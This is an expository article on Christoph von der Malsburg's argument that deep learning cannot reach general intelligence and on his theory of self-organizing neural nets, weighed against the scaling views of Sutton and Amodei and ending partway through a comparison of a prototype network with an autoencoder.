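# Christoph von der Malsburg's proposals for brain-inspired general intelligence

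## Why von der Malsburg thinks AI needs a new start

Christoph von der Malsburg is a German physicist and brain theorist who argues that deep learning, the method behind nearly all current artificial intelligence, cannot reach the general intelligence of animals and people. He thinks networks that organize their own wiring could. He took a doctorate in elementary particle physics, with work at CERN, and then spent years at a Max Planck institute in Göttingen, according to *Prof. Dr. Christoph von der Malsburg*, his page at the Frankfurt Institute for Advanced Studies. There he began studying how the visual system develops. His 1973 model showed how cells in the visual cortex could come to respond to edges at particular angles, and a 1976 model, built with David Willshaw, showed how nerve fibres from the eye could sort themselves into an orderly map. He later divided his time between professorships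 in Los Angeles and Bochum, co-founded two companies, joined the Frankfurt institute in 2007 and held a visiting professorship in Zurich.

Von der Malsburg wants to explain what he calls natural intelligence. In *A Theory of Natural Intelligence* (2022), he, Stadelmann and Grewe define it as the ability to pursue general goals successfully in varying contexts. Such goals include feeding oneself, avoiding danger and producing offspring. By this definition, a squirrel is intelligent but a chess program is not. He uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) less often, to mean AI that equals humans across the range of mental abilities.

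Deep learning trains a layered artificial neural network on examples. The training program compares the network's output for each input with the desired output. A procedure called back-propagation then calculates how much each connection contributed to the error, and the connection is adjusted slightly. A large language model (LLM) is trained this way to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text.

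Any such learner needs an inductive bias, meaning built-in assumptions that let it generalize from limited data. Endlessly many rules fit any finite set of examples, and the learner needs these assumptions to choose one, as when a person draws a straight line through five points on a graph. Von der Malsburg connects this with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that can generate a structure. The fractal pictures known as Julia sets have low complexity because a one-line formula produces their endless detail, whereas a long record of coin tosses has no program much shorter than itself.

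### The complaint against deep learning

Von der Malsburg set out his present position twice in 2026. In July he wrote an opinion piece titled "AI needs a new start!" for the German physicists' magazine Physik Journal (2026). In September he gave an interview to the secular news service hpd, *Gegenwärtige KI ist nur ein gefährliches Spielzeug in der Hand des Menschen* (2026). The headline quotes him calling present-day AI a dangerous toy in human hands.

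Much of von der Malsburg's complaint is that current AI depends on human labour. The image-recognition system that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues presented in 2012 learned from millions of photographs that people had labelled with the names of objects. Developers of humanoid robots have to demonstrate billions of movements, and von der Malsburg expects a long wait for a useful household robot. Language models start with material that is already abstract, but he told hpd that they cannot by themselves make contact with the natural environment or apply functional or ethical principles stated in abstract form. The claim about principles is hard to reconcile with ordinary use, since people routinely give language models a written rule and the models apply it to a new case, though not always reliably.

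He considers AI's lack of fixed goals a worse failing. He told hpd that intelligence is the successful pursuit of such goals in changing circumstances. Part of this criticism therefore follows from his definition, under which a system with no goals of its own isn't intelligent, whatever problems it solves. He compares AI with the squirrel, which he says in Physik Journal understands its surroundings from birth, without prior learning. In the 2022 paper, he and his colleagues say more carefully that a brain gets its basic toolkit partly before birth and partly through the young animal's own experiments in moving and sensing.

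He traces both failings to the way artificial networks represent things. He says current AI works with unstructured collections of individual features. To represent the glass on the table in front of him, a system would need to capture the whole glass, including its fine details and their spatial relations. One general mechanism could then relate things at different levels of abstraction by matching similar details in similar arrangements. A child does this without effort when it recognizes a stick figure as its grandmother.

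In Physik Journal he gives the technical cause, which is that deep learning modifies the connections from input to output until they agree with the teaching material but does not make them agree with one another. This is right about what back-propagation measures, which is error at the output, but less clearly right about the result. Each connection's adjustment depends on the current values of the others, so trained connections do come to fit together, though only in whatever way lowers the error.

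The transformer, the network design behind current language models, is a harder case for his argument. Its central mechanism, attention, compares the elements of an input with each other. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Critique of Connectionism*, von der Malsburg (2023) himself describes attention as picking out sets of elements that bear regular relations to each other and combining them into new representations, so "unstructured" seems a poor description of it.

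### Physics, brain theory and engineering

Von der Malsburg argues that physicists already know how agreement among parts produces a whole. Atoms combine into molecules and molecules into condensed matter, with new collective properties appearing at each step. His example in Physik Journal is the Potts model, a grid on which every site takes one of many "spin" states. In his example, the grid represents the primary visual cortex, and each spin represents a velocity of image motion at that site. Nearby sites reinforce each other when their velocities roughly agree and suppress each other when they clearly differ. Such a system separates a coherently moving object from its background, as newborns can, without needing labels. Because physicists understand phase transitions and self-organization, he wants them to lead AI away from what he calls its stamp collecting and towards principles.

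Von der Malsburg has been equally critical of neuroscience. In *Concerning the Neuronal Code* (2018), he notes that biologists have long had the complete wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, with its 302 neurons and more than 8,000 synapses (the junctions between neurons), but still cannot explain the worm's behaviour from it. He argues that data need to be combined with assumptions and a theoretical construction, as in Maxwell's electromagnetism or Boltzmann's account of heat. In a 2021 essay, *Toward Understanding the Neural Code of the Brain*, he complains that brain researchers bury fundamental questions under professional methodology, and that even computational neuroscientists almost wholly neglect self-organization.

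Engineers meanwhile went ahead without either discipline. Von der Malsburg wrote in 2023 that they built the new systems "with very little regard to science", and that the result is "a mind in a bottle" that nobody can understand, because the trained tables of numbers look like noise. This is a persuasive argument that theory is necessary for *understanding* a mind, but a weaker argument that it is necessary for building one. The best counterexample in the paper is the transformer, which he credits to engineering and industry.

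Von der Malsburg does not expect persuasion alone to change the field's direction. He told hpd that the current technology may first have to run into a financial crisis, if revenues fail to cover the investment, or a regulatory one, if nobody can keep the behaviour of these systems within bounds.

### The information argument

His main positive argument for a different design starts with a count of bits. The 2021 essay and the 2022 paper compare the information in the genome with the information in the brain's wiring. Von der Malsburg (2021), in *Human Learning vs. ANN Learning*, a talk at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW), adds a comparison with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He gives some figures in bits and others in bytes, so the last column below converts them all to gigabytes.

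| Quantity | His calculation | Gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome | 3.3 billion bases × 2 bits | about 0.8 |
| List of the brain's connections | 10^14 synapses × 33 bits | about 410,000 |
| Virtual-reality simulation of a nursery | comparison with computer games | under 10 |
| Lifetime intake into permanent memory | 1–2 bits per second | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Raw sensory input to a child in three years | 1 megabit × 5 per second × 8 hours a day = 160 terabits | about 20,000 |
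| Training text of GPT-3 | 300 billion tokens × 20 bits = 6 terabits | about 750 |

Identifying one target among 10^10 neurons takes 33 bits, since log₂(10^10) ≈ 33. Von der Malsburg rounds the genome to one gigabyte and the wiring to one petabyte, a million gigabytes. The petabyte is about two and a half times too high, but this hardly matters because the wiring list is still half a million times longer than the genome.

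Experience does not seem to supply enough information to fill the gap, because a games engine can render a small child's visual world and people commit only a bit or two per second to lasting memory. So the program that generates the brain's wiring must be far shorter than a full description of that wiring. This means the brain has low Kolmogorov complexity, and von der Malsburg and colleagues conclude that structural regularity "totally" dominates it. Genes and experience only select from the patterns that development can produce, which are a tiny subset of all possible wirings. They argue that the natural environment also has low complexity, because a modest program can imitate it. They hypothesize that the brain's regularity matches the environment's, and that this match is the brain's inductive bias. It would explain why a child who has seen a cat, a dog and a horse needs only one picture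 to recognize an okapi. On this account, the program that generates the wiring is network self-organization, a loop in which connections shape activity and activity reshapes connections until a stable pattern remains.

The counting argument shows that genes cannot list the brain's connections one by one, but it gives weaker support to the conclusion that those connections are regular. A very short program can give the instruction to wire neurons at random. The resulting network has almost no regularity, and its Kolmogorov complexity is high because it includes the results of the random draws, but the genome never had to contain those results. Development is noisy, and von der Malsburg's own models begin from partly random connections, so he also needs to claim that self-organization removes the noise. Decades of experiments and simulations support this claim for the fibres running from the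 eye to the midbrain, but it remains a proposal for the brain as a whole.

There is some independent evidence that order comes before experience, and it contradicts von der Malsburg's first model. That 1973 model needed patterned visual input to develop its map of edge directions, but Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel showed a year later that such maps form in animals that have never seen anything. Von der Malsburg acknowledges this, and says that the explanation he now finds most convincing relies on waves of spontaneous activity that cross the retina before birth.

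His estimates for experience also leave things out. The figure for lasting memory, from the psychologist Thomas Landauer, covers what people remember, but years of seeing may also tune the visual system in ways that no memory test would detect. The nursery of under ten gigabytes includes what a child sees but omits parents who respond to the child. A simulated parent that could hold a conversation would need something like a language model.

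In a lecture in Nuremberg in October 2026, von der Malsburg said that over 99 percent of the information in the brain is emergent, as hpd's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports. His figures support this if "information" means the length of a full description. If it means the length of the shortest program that generates that description, emergence adds no information, which was the reason for invoking Kolmogorov.

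Even if the brain is as regular as von der Malsburg thinks, its low complexity does not show which regularity matters. Crystals and soap bubbles, his own examples, are highly ordered structures with short recipes, but they don't learn. He accepts that a bias helps only if it suits the domain. His argument therefore depends on the claim that self-organized patterns suit the natural world, which counting bits cannot establish.

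The genome is a short specification for the brain, but the systems von der Malsburg criticizes have short specifications too. He remarks that "surprisingly concise programs" specify a transformer's data framework, operation and learning procedure. He can answer that these programs produce an empty frame that only masses of human text can fill, whereas a brain has useful structure before it starts learning. That is a fair answer, but it rests on a claim about how brains develop, not on the size of the genome.

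By von der Malsburg's own figures, a child receives about 26 times as much raw data as GPT-3 did, which contradicts the common picture of a child who learns from almost nothing. He argues that the child's 160 terabits are mostly repetition, because they come from a world that fits into ten gigabytes. But this repetition is useful to a learner. A network needs thousands of views of one cup, in different light and from different sides, to learn what stays the same, and engineers deliberately create such variety by shifting and cropping training images. The comparison is also dated, since at his 20 bits per token, a model trained on eight trillion tokens would receive as much data as the child. The child's advantage is easier to defend on other grounds, because it hears far fewer words than any language model is trained on and generalizes from a narrow environment to a wider world.

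### The case for scale

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward instead of from examples, drew the opposite conclusion from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that built-in knowledge repeatedly helped at first and then held progress back, while general methods made use of increasingly cheap computation. The chess methods that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract.

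Sutton then writes, in conflict with von der Malsburg's view, that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He lists space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries among the things designers should stop trying to build in, and says they should build in only the methods that can discover such structure. Von der Malsburg had read the essay by 2021 and agreed with this second point. One of his ZHAW slides says that the structure of objects, space and transformations "should develop on its own, not be put in manually", and self-organization is a general method for finding structure. The two men disagree about how simple the world is. A games engine can render the look of a forest with little computation, but the animals in the forest may not be as easy to predict. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton has since gone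 further with a "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator.

He is not an advocate for language models either. According to the same page, he puts LLMs at roughly a quarter of intelligence, and his new company aims to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is a better example of someone who believes that scaling the present approach will go most of the way to general intelligence, though he has a commercial stake in being right. He gave his current view in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

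Amodei still holds the "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, which says that clever new methods matter little compared with raw computing power, the quantity, quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, a training objective that can keep scaling, and numerical stability. Part of his evidence is that GPT-1, trained on a narrow range of literary text, generalized badly, while GPT-2, trained on a broad scrape of the internet, began to complete patterns it had never seen, including a crude linear regression on house prices. He now sees the same in reinforcement learning, where performance on a wide variety of tasks rises in proportion to the logarithm of training time. Reinforcement learning bears on two of von der Malsburg's charges because the model works towards a goal and learns from its own attempts, although people still choose the goals and build the tasks.

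Amodei concedes that language models learn less efficiently than people, since they train on trillions of tokens, far more words than any human sees. He calls this a genuine puzzle that probably does not matter. He suggests that pre-training, the first long phase of training on general text, lies somewhere between human learning and human evolution, because people inherit many of their assumptions while a language model starts from random numbers and has to acquire them. Once trained, a model adapts quickly to new material within a context of up to a million tokens.

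This is the best reply to von der Malsburg that the advocates of scale have, and one can take it further than Amodei does. An animal can inherit only what fits into its genome, but engineers can train a network inefficiently once and then copy the whole network to as many machines as they like. An inductive bias acquired at great expense then serves the same purpose as an inherited one, and sample efficiency becomes a question of cost. Von der Malsburg had partly accepted the analogy himself in 2021, when he noted on a slide that the generation of intelligence in these systems is "akin to evolution".

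The reply works where broad data exist or where a program can check success, as in mathematics and code, but it applies less clearly to a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen. Patel raised a related point, which he presented as a paraphrase of Sutton. If models had the core of human learning, he said, nobody would need to build special training environments to teach them Excel or a web browser. Amodei answered that such environments are meant to provide breadth, and he predicted that generalization would follow, as it did for text. He thinks the early signs support this prediction.

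### How his verdict moved

Von der Malsburg was less dismissive in 2018, when he thought the field was drifting towards artificial brains. In *Concerning the Neuronal Code*, he compared the build-up of computing power, applications and investment to water behind a dam, and wrote that correct answers about how the brain encodes mental content would be enough to break the dam.

By November 2021, von der Malsburg was impressed by what engineers had achieved with transformers. According to the ZHAW slides, transformers had overcome supervised learning and the "single-neuron dogma", and had shown that neural circuits can represent language. The slides also include the phrase "Chomski proved wrong", presumably about whether a machine could learn language from examples. Behaviour, semantics and generalization remained problems. In an essay from the same year, he writes that transformers offer a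 neural framework wide enough to represent mental content, and even contain an equivalent of the rapidly changing connections he had long proposed for the brain. But he calls the framework "totally passive" because it needs exhaustive training material and cannot generalize beyond it.

Von der Malsburg's assessment of AI was most favorable in 2023, after GPT-4 was released. He called recent AI achievements an "essential breakthrough" toward understanding and replicating the mind, and a proof of principle that mind is possible on a physical basis. He acknowledged that these systems handle compositional structure, the ability to build and recombine wholes from parts, which critics had said neural networks could not do. But he said they still lacked drives of their own and could not learn directly from their environment, and he suggested that their learning algorithms might be better seen as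 copying devices.

Two years later, von der Malsburg's tone had changed. In *Beyond single neurons* (2025), the abstract of a lecture in Tel Aviv, he says that current AI models are built on the assumption that single neurons encode whole mental objects, a dogma he had listed in 2021 as overcome. He went on to call for a new start and to describe current AI as a dangerous toy.

Von der Malsburg repeats his objections about drives and human training material in all these statements, but he has reversed his position on representation. In 2021 and 2023 he granted that engineers had found a workable way for a network to hold structured mental content. In 2026 he told hpd that AI's central weakness is the lack of any viable concept of how neurons represent a thing such as a glass. The Physik Journal piece does not mention attention or retract the earlier concession. Perhaps he now requires more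 of a representation than he did in 2023, namely that its parts hold it together by supporting one another and that it form without a teacher.

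## How self-organized networks could represent the world

Von der Malsburg's model case for network self-organization is the bundle of nerve fibres that grows from the retina to the tectum, a visual centre in the midbrain. The fibres arrive largely disordered but soon form a smooth map, in which neighbouring points on the retina connect to neighbouring points on the tectum. In his 2021 essay, he calls this "the hydrogen atom of brain organization" because it is easy to study experimentally and theoretically.

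Chemical gradients first guide the fibres to roughly the right places. Cells in the young retina then fire spontaneously. They fire in small clusters because short connections link each cell to its neighbours. Their signals travel down the fibres and set off similar clusters in the tectum. A fibre grows stronger when the cells at both its ends fire together, at the expense of other fibres that leave the same retinal cell or reach the same tectal cell.

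A simple case has two neighbouring retinal cells, A and B, two neighbouring tectal cells, 1 and 2, and a fibre already running from A to 1. When A fires, it excites B through the retina and 1 through the fibre, and 1 then excites 2. B and 2 therefore fire at almost the same time, and any fibre between them grows. Two routes now lead from A to 2, one through B and one through 1, and each makes the other more likely to fire cell 2. Von der Malsburg calls this cooperation, or consistency. His other rule, sparsity, limits the number and strength of each cell's inputs, so connections compete, and those that rarely help to fire the cell disappear.

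The process can get stuck if two regions each form an orderly map but the maps do not line up. To avoid this, von der Malsburg proposes starting with large clusters and diffuse connections and letting both shrink, so that the coarse layout settles before the detail. The chemical gradients help to exclude a mirror-image map, which would also keep neighbours together. Researchers long disagreed about whether electrical activity or marker molecules organize the maps. Von der Malsburg first favoured electrical activity, then marker molecules, and finally concluded from the experiments that both matter.

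In *A Vision Architecture* (2014), von der Malsburg predicted that if the same rules shape the cortex, researchers who map brain wiring should find it full of four-cornered loops like the one through A, B, 1 and 2. Finding these loops would not strongly favor these rules over others, because any learning rule that links cells with common inputs will produce some of them.

### From fragments to nets

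In humans, only about a million fibres leave each retina, but the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, has about 140 million neurons. Many neurons can therefore respond to the same local feature, such as an edge at a certain angle, while connecting to different neighbours.

Small patches of texture recur all the time, although a whole image never occurs twice. The neurons that respond to a common patch fire together so often that the connections among them settle into a stable pattern, called a net fragment. Von der Malsburg and colleagues compare these fragments to the codebook of an image-compression program, which stores frequent patches once and builds pictures out of them. Unlike codebook entries, net fragments share neurons. The fragments that respond to adjoining patches of a cup overlap, and together they form a net that covers the whole cup.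 Each time, the net is a new combination of existing fragments. In his Tel Aviv lecture, von der Malsburg compared the fragments to jigsaw pieces that have to fit together.

A set of neurons counts as a net only if every neuron in it receives a minimum number of signals, "say, a few dozen", from other active neurons in the set. In his 2023 paper, von der Malsburg shows with a short calculation that random wiring cannot meet this condition. A cortical neuron has about 10,000 excitatory inputs, so if one neuron in 10,000 is active, an average of one of these inputs is active. Under random wiring, the number of active inputs roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events. With a mean of 1, the probability of exactly *k* active inputs is e⁻¹/*k*!, and adding up the terms from *k* = 24 gives a chance of about 6 in 10^25 that a neuron has 24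 or more. The conclusion also holds for a lower threshold. Von der Malsburg cites an estimate that ten simultaneous signals can fire a neuron, and only about one neuron in nine million would receive that many by chance.

So if cortical neurons keep each other active, development must have given them very specific connections. But the calculation does not show that they do. Signals from the senses might keep them active instead, in which case the cortex would not need nets.

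A net becomes active in two stages. Sensory signals first cause a broad burst, in which between one in 1,000 and one in 100 neurons fire. The minimum does not apply at this stage, because sensory fibres connect close to the point where a neuron triggers its output. A wave of inhibition then silences every neuron that gets too little support from others in the burst, leaving only the net active.

Much depends on the size of the burst. If one neuron in 1,000 fires, an average neuron has ten active inputs by chance, and about one neuron in 8,000 has 24 or more. In the primary visual cortex, 140,000 neurons would fire, and roughly 17 that do not belong to the net would pass the test, then lose their support once the others fall silent. If one neuron in 100 fires, an average neuron has 100 active inputs by chance, so nearly every neuron in the burst would survive. The inhibition would then have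 to start with a much higher threshold and lower it as activity falls, which is more complicated than the two stages he describes.

Because a neuron stays active only as part of a larger pattern, the whole picture affects how the brain interprets each part. Von der Malsburg illustrates this with a trick image in which a seated person doubles as the nose of a large face. The Potts model of motion that he described in Physik Journal is a simpler case. The velocity at a grid site that covers only a straight edge is ambiguous, because many motions look the same through such a small window. A corner further along the object allows only one velocity, and its influence spreads from site to site until the object stands out as a unit. The model starts with suitable interactions between sites, which a brain would have to develop.

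### "John loves Mary"

Von der Malsburg developed this theory to solve the binding problem, the problem of representing which features or roles belong together when many are active at once. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn illustrated it in 1988 with the sentence "John loves Mary". If a network has one neuron for each word, the same set {John, loves, Mary} is active for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". Neurons for roles, such as John-subject and Mary-object, remove this ambiguity, but whatever the network learns about Mary-object does not carry over to Mary-subject, which is a separate neuron. Role neurons also fail when someone thinks that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally. The active set {John-subject, loves, Mary-object, Bill-subject, hates, Sally-object} is the same as for the thought that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. A neuron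 for each complete sentence would avoid the confusion, but no brain could have one for every possible sentence.

Von der Malsburg thinks this criticism was fair. He answers that both the active neurons and the active connections between them carry meaning. "John loves Mary" would be a single net that contains many neurons for the details of John, Mary and loving, others for the abstract pattern of subject, verb and object, and links that tie John to the subject and Mary to the object. To represent "Mary loves John", the brain could reuse most of the fragments and change the links. The 2023 paper offers no working model of such a sentence, but there is a precedent in vision, a network he and Elie Bienenstock published in 1987 that could distinguish images represented by the same feature neurons purely by how those neurons were connected.

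This answer requires connections that switch on and off as fast as a person thinks. In the 2018 essay, von der Malsburg admits that this is "far from being a generally accepted feature" of neural theory. One way to switch connections without changing the synapses is to have several neurons represent the same feature but connect to different neighbours. Inhibition silences all of them except the one that the current net supports, so changing which neuron is active also changes which connections are in use.

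This solution seems to bring back part of the original difficulty when it is applied to sentences. If one of John's neurons is active when he is the subject and another when he is the object, these neurons look rather like the role neurons that Fodor and Pylyshyn rejected. One difference is that the same input excites every neuron in the group, so the brain has a physical sign that they all stand for the same man. A working model would still have to show that what the brain learns through one neuron carries over to the others.

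### The dispute over synchrony

His first solution to the binding problem, the correlation theory of 1981, relied on timing. Neurons that represent parts of the same thing would fire together, at different moments from neurons that represent other things. Synapses would strengthen and weaken within a fraction of a second to support these groupings. Milner had proposed a similar role for timing, according to *Neural synchrony in cortical networks*, a review of the field.

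In 1986 von der Malsburg and Schneider applied the theory to the cocktail-party problem of picking out one voice among several. The frequencies that make up one voice start, rise and fall together. In their model each neuron responded to one frequency, and connections between neurons with correlated activity quickly strengthened, which synchronized those neurons further. Eventually all the neurons for one voice fired in a shared rhythm, out of step with those for the other voices.

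Experiments at first seemed to support him. *Recurrent dynamics in the cerebral cortex* reports that neurons up to seven millimetres apart in the visual cortex of awake kittens fired together with millisecond precision when a continuous contour activated them. But other neuroscientists argued from models that cortical neurons could not use such fine timing. Anthony Movshon, the most outspoken critic, challenged supporters to show synchrony across all the neurons that respond to an object, and von der Malsburg concedes that nobody ever did.

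Roelfsema (2023) continues the criticism in *Solving the binding problem*, arguing that neurons form an assembly by raising their firing rates and need neither oscillate nor synchronize. Medical Xpress (2023) quotes him as saying "we have known for years" that the synchronization theory is incorrect. In his view, grouping features only becomes relevant when a person attends to an object, for instance to grasp it.

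Von der Malsburg had replied to the earlier critics in 2021. He complained that when the field gave up on synchrony, it also lost interest in the binding problem. It had also ignored the other half of his proposal, the rapid changes in connections, perhaps because they are hard to measure. By then he relied less on synchrony. In his later models, the active connections represent what belongs together, and synchrony mainly helps to form new connections.

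This change protects his theory from much of Roelfsema's criticism. Nets are compatible with raised firing rates, since their neurons excite each other. A higher firing rate can mark the parts of an attended object, but it cannot by itself show whether John loves Mary or Mary loves John. Von der Malsburg similarly grants that conventional networks can separate an object from its background, but says that the binding problem goes far beyond this. However, the change also makes the theory harder to test, because experimenters could look for synchrony with electrodes but have no comparable way to watch thousands of connections switch on and off.

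### Matching one net to another

Whenever the eye moves, the image of a cup lands on a different part of the retina, and a different net represents it in the primary visual cortex. To recognize the cup, the brain has to relate all these nets to one stored model, which von der Malsburg places in the inferotemporal cortex, a higher visual area. He calls this relation a homeomorphic mapping, a term he adapts from topology. Each neuron in one net links to exactly one neuron of the same feature type in the other, and neighbours link to neighbours.

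The brain cannot grow new fibres with each glance, so the fibres for all these mappings must already exist, and the brain must select the right ones quickly. It selects them in small sets, which von der Malsburg calls maplets. Each maplet connects a patch of the visual cortex, point by point, with a patch of the area that holds the models. Each maplet has a control unit, whose synapses sit beside those of the maplet's fibres on the target neurons. The fibres can excite their targets only while the control unit is active.

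A maplet's control unit becomes more active the more closely the signals on the maplet's fibres resemble the activity of the target neurons. Two control units inhibit each other if their maplets would connect different parts of the image to the same part of the model, and excite each other if their maplets join smoothly. The brain thus finds the right mapping and the right model together. An earlier version of the theory had to develop each mapping from scratch, and von der Malsburg calculates that real neurons would have taken 10 to 100 seconds to recognize a face that way.

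Maplets could also explain fast learning. The same maplets can compensate for a change of position or size in any object, so the brain only has to store one model of an unfamiliar object, and existing maplets can link that model to later images. Von der Malsburg and colleagues cite experiments in which people recognized new objects in a different position and pose after one brief look.

This explanation works best when the same surface stays in view. If someone turns the cup until its handle disappears and its other side appears, no one-to-one mapping can link the new image to the stored one. According to the 2018 essay, a full model of an object therefore requires inspection from many angles. The brain also needs a long period of preparation before the single exposure, because it must first acquire the maplets. In a 2015 simulation by Fernandes and von der Malsburg, control units began without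 any fixed set of fibres and gradually connected to sets that were repeatedly active together.

### From objects to schemas

A schema is an abstract pattern that fits many concrete cases. According to hpd, von der Malsburg's example in his Nuremberg lecture was a face as a typical arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth. He thinks the brain matches a schema to a situation just as it matches a stored model to an image. In the 2018 essay, *N* is the net for the situation and *S* is the net for the schema. The schema fits if *N* contains a smaller net *N′* whose elements pair off one-to-one with those of *S*, so that paired elements have the same type and connected elements pair with connected elements.

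Von der Malsburg mentioned to hpd a child's drawing of a grandmother, which might consist of a circle, a vertical line and four shorter lines. It leaves out almost everything about her, but its parts correspond to her head, body, arms and legs and are in the right places. He sees the same process when a lawyer decides which precedent applies to a case, or when a listener takes in the grammar of a sentence. In Tel Aviv he said that schematic nets could generalize across types of scene and so greatly reduce the learning required.

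Here von der Malsburg goes beyond what his models have demonstrated. Simulations have matched images of faces to stored faces and to a general face schema. The 2022 paper calls it "tempting" to treat this face matching as a special case of schema matching, and only "conceivable" that a schema, a concrete case and the mapping between them form one net. In 2021 he made the general claim while explicitly assuming that the vision models would generalize. In the 2026 interview he dropped these qualifications and described the mechanism as the way the brain works.

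The qualifications are worth keeping. Images and stored models both lie on two-dimensional sheets, where it is clear which elements are neighbours, and the neurons have definite feature types. A legal case does not come with such a layout. The 2018 essay itself notes that finding one network inside another is intractable in general, because the search can become impractically long as the networks grow. Efficient methods exist for special cases, such as networks that can be drawn on a flat surface without crossing lines, or networks with labelled elements.

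The labels are a problem even in the grandmother example. A pencil line and a real arm excite different feature detectors in the visual cortex, so a mapping that preserves feature types can connect them only if the brain has already classified both as arms. Von der Malsburg recognizes this difficulty for sentences, saying that John must carry a feature such as "sentient entity" before a general pattern about emotional relationships can apply to him. But if the brain must first learn to assign such features, much of the abstraction happens before the matching begins, and his theory explains less about that part.

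### What nets would add to transformers

Von der Malsburg conceded in 2023 that transformers have already overcome the difficulty Fodor and Pylyshyn described, and he gave translation between languages as an example. He thinks transformers work on the principle he recommends, because they give each word a rich set of features and find structure that different expressions share. The ability to handle "John loves Mary" is therefore no reason to prefer nets over transformers.

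He could still argue that a net reaches its decisions as a whole, while a network that passes signals in one direction settles on them too early, based on local details. This was a reasonable criticism of older image-recognition networks, but it applies less to transformers, because each layer can revise its interpretation of one element based on the others.

Nets might also be easier to interpret than a trained transformer. Von der Malsburg suggests reading their active neurons as statements about the current situation and their active connections as the reasons for those statements. But if one in 10,000 neurons is active, a net in the primary visual cortex could include 14,000 neurons, many of which also belong to other nets. Someone who examined the wiring without knowing which neurons fire together might find it as hard to interpret as a transformer.

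His objection that current AI depends on human material does not rule out transformers, since engineers can also train them on a robot's own camera images and movements. The stronger argument for nets is that they might need far fewer examples. Attention can relate any element of the input to any other, so a transformer has to learn during training which of these relations matter. Nets allow only mappings that preserve types and neighbours, so they have much less to learn if the world is arranged that way.

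Related points on a visible surface are mostly close together, but related words in a sentence can be far apart. Transformers probably handle language so well partly because they can connect any word with any other. A net that represents a sentence would need neighbours defined by grammar or meaning instead of position. Von der Malsburg expects self-organization to produce such nets too, but his worked-out examples all start from sheets of neurons, like the retina and the tectum, where the neighbours are given in advance.

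## What the prototypes and today's AI show

Researchers have tested the two main mechanisms of von der Malsburg's theory separately. Experiments with faces tested matching one net to another, and a more recent project tested whether a network can learn net fragments and build nets from them.

### Matching faces

In 1997 Laurenz Wiskott, von der Malsburg and two colleagues published *Face Recognition by Elastic Bunch Graph Matching*. Their program describes a face as a graph, with nodes on landmarks such as the pupils and the corners of the mouth. Each node records how a set of image filters responds there. To find the landmarks in a new photograph, the program shifts and stretches a general face graph until its features match the image without too much distortion. The general graph draws on about 70 sample faces, and the program can match the eye to one sample and the chin to another. It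 then compares the fitted graph with one stored graph for each known person. In a test with frontal photographs of 250 people, it picked the right person 98 percent of the time. It did much worse when the new and stored photographs showed the head at different angles.

Philipp Wolfrum, von der Malsburg and two colleagues rebuilt this kind of matching with simulated neurons in 2008. Their network worked out a face's position and identity together and recognized faces about as well as conventional programs of the time. The designers supplied its wiring, so it tested matching but not self-organization.

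Deep learning then overtook both systems. In 2015 Google's FaceNet reached 99.63 percent accuracy in judging whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs came from news coverage, with uncontrolled lighting and poses, which made the task harder in those respects. FaceNet's developers trained it on at least 100 million photographs. Once prepared, both FaceNet and the 1997 program can recognize a new person from a single picture. The 1997 program shows that the right built-in structure can greatly reduce the data needed, which is von der Malsburg's point. But the general method with more data was more accurate, as Sutton would have predicted.

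### A network that learned straight lines

*The Cooperative Network Architecture* (Sager, Grewe, von der Malsburg and colleagues, 2025) presents the first concrete implementation of nets. It appeared in *Neural Computation*, which also put a picture of the paper's net fragments on the cover, according to ZHAW. The March 2025 version describes a two-stage network that works on black-and-white images of 32 by 32 pixels.

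The first stage does not learn. It applies four hand-made filters at every position. Each filter detects a short piece of line in one orientation (vertical, horizontal or one of the two diagonals) and turns a signal on or off.

The second stage has ten neurons for each filter at each position, or 40,960 in all. These ten "alternative neurons" follow von der Malsburg's proposal to use several neurons for one feature. Their lateral connections reach up to five pixels, and only the neuron whose connections best match the activity around it may fire. A horizontal piece of line can therefore activate one neuron when it is part of a horizontal line and another when it is part of a line that rises at 20 degrees.

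The network processes an image in repeated steps. Each neuron adds up its input from the first stage and from its active neighbours. The program divides this total by the largest total among neurons of the same type, which gives a score between 0 and 1, and then raises the score to a power. The power starts at 1.2 and grows by 0.2 at each step. A neuron becomes inactive if the result is below a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, a neuron with a score of 0.8 stays active in the first step, because 0.8^1.2 ≈ 0.77. Two steps later, if its score is still 0.8, it becomes inactive, because 0.8^1.6 is just under 0.7. Its neighbours then lose its input, so some of them may become inactive too.

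This rising attenuation replaces the single wave of inhibition in von der Malsburg's theory. It also eases the problem of large bursts, in which random neurons get a lot of support by chance. The score is relative to the highest support any neuron gets, so the absolute support a neuron needs rises and falls with the general level of activity. A brain would need some way to compute that maximum.

The network learns by a Hebbian rule. After each image, the program strengthens a lateral connection if the two neurons it joins tended to fire together, and weakens it if they tended to fire apart. The rule needs no labels. The network saw about 30,000 training images, each showing one of 59 straight lines through the centre, so each line came up roughly 500 times.

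Sager and colleagues then switched learning off and tested the network on kinked lines, digits, letters, and drawings of objects such as a house, a star and a clock. They compared it with an autoencoder, a conventional network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it.

| | Cooperative Network Architecture | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable connections | about 213,000 | 777,000 |
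| Training images shown | 30,000 | 2 million |
| Shapes absent from training | represented | not captured |
| Noise at which lines stay recognizable | up to 59% | up to 11.5% |
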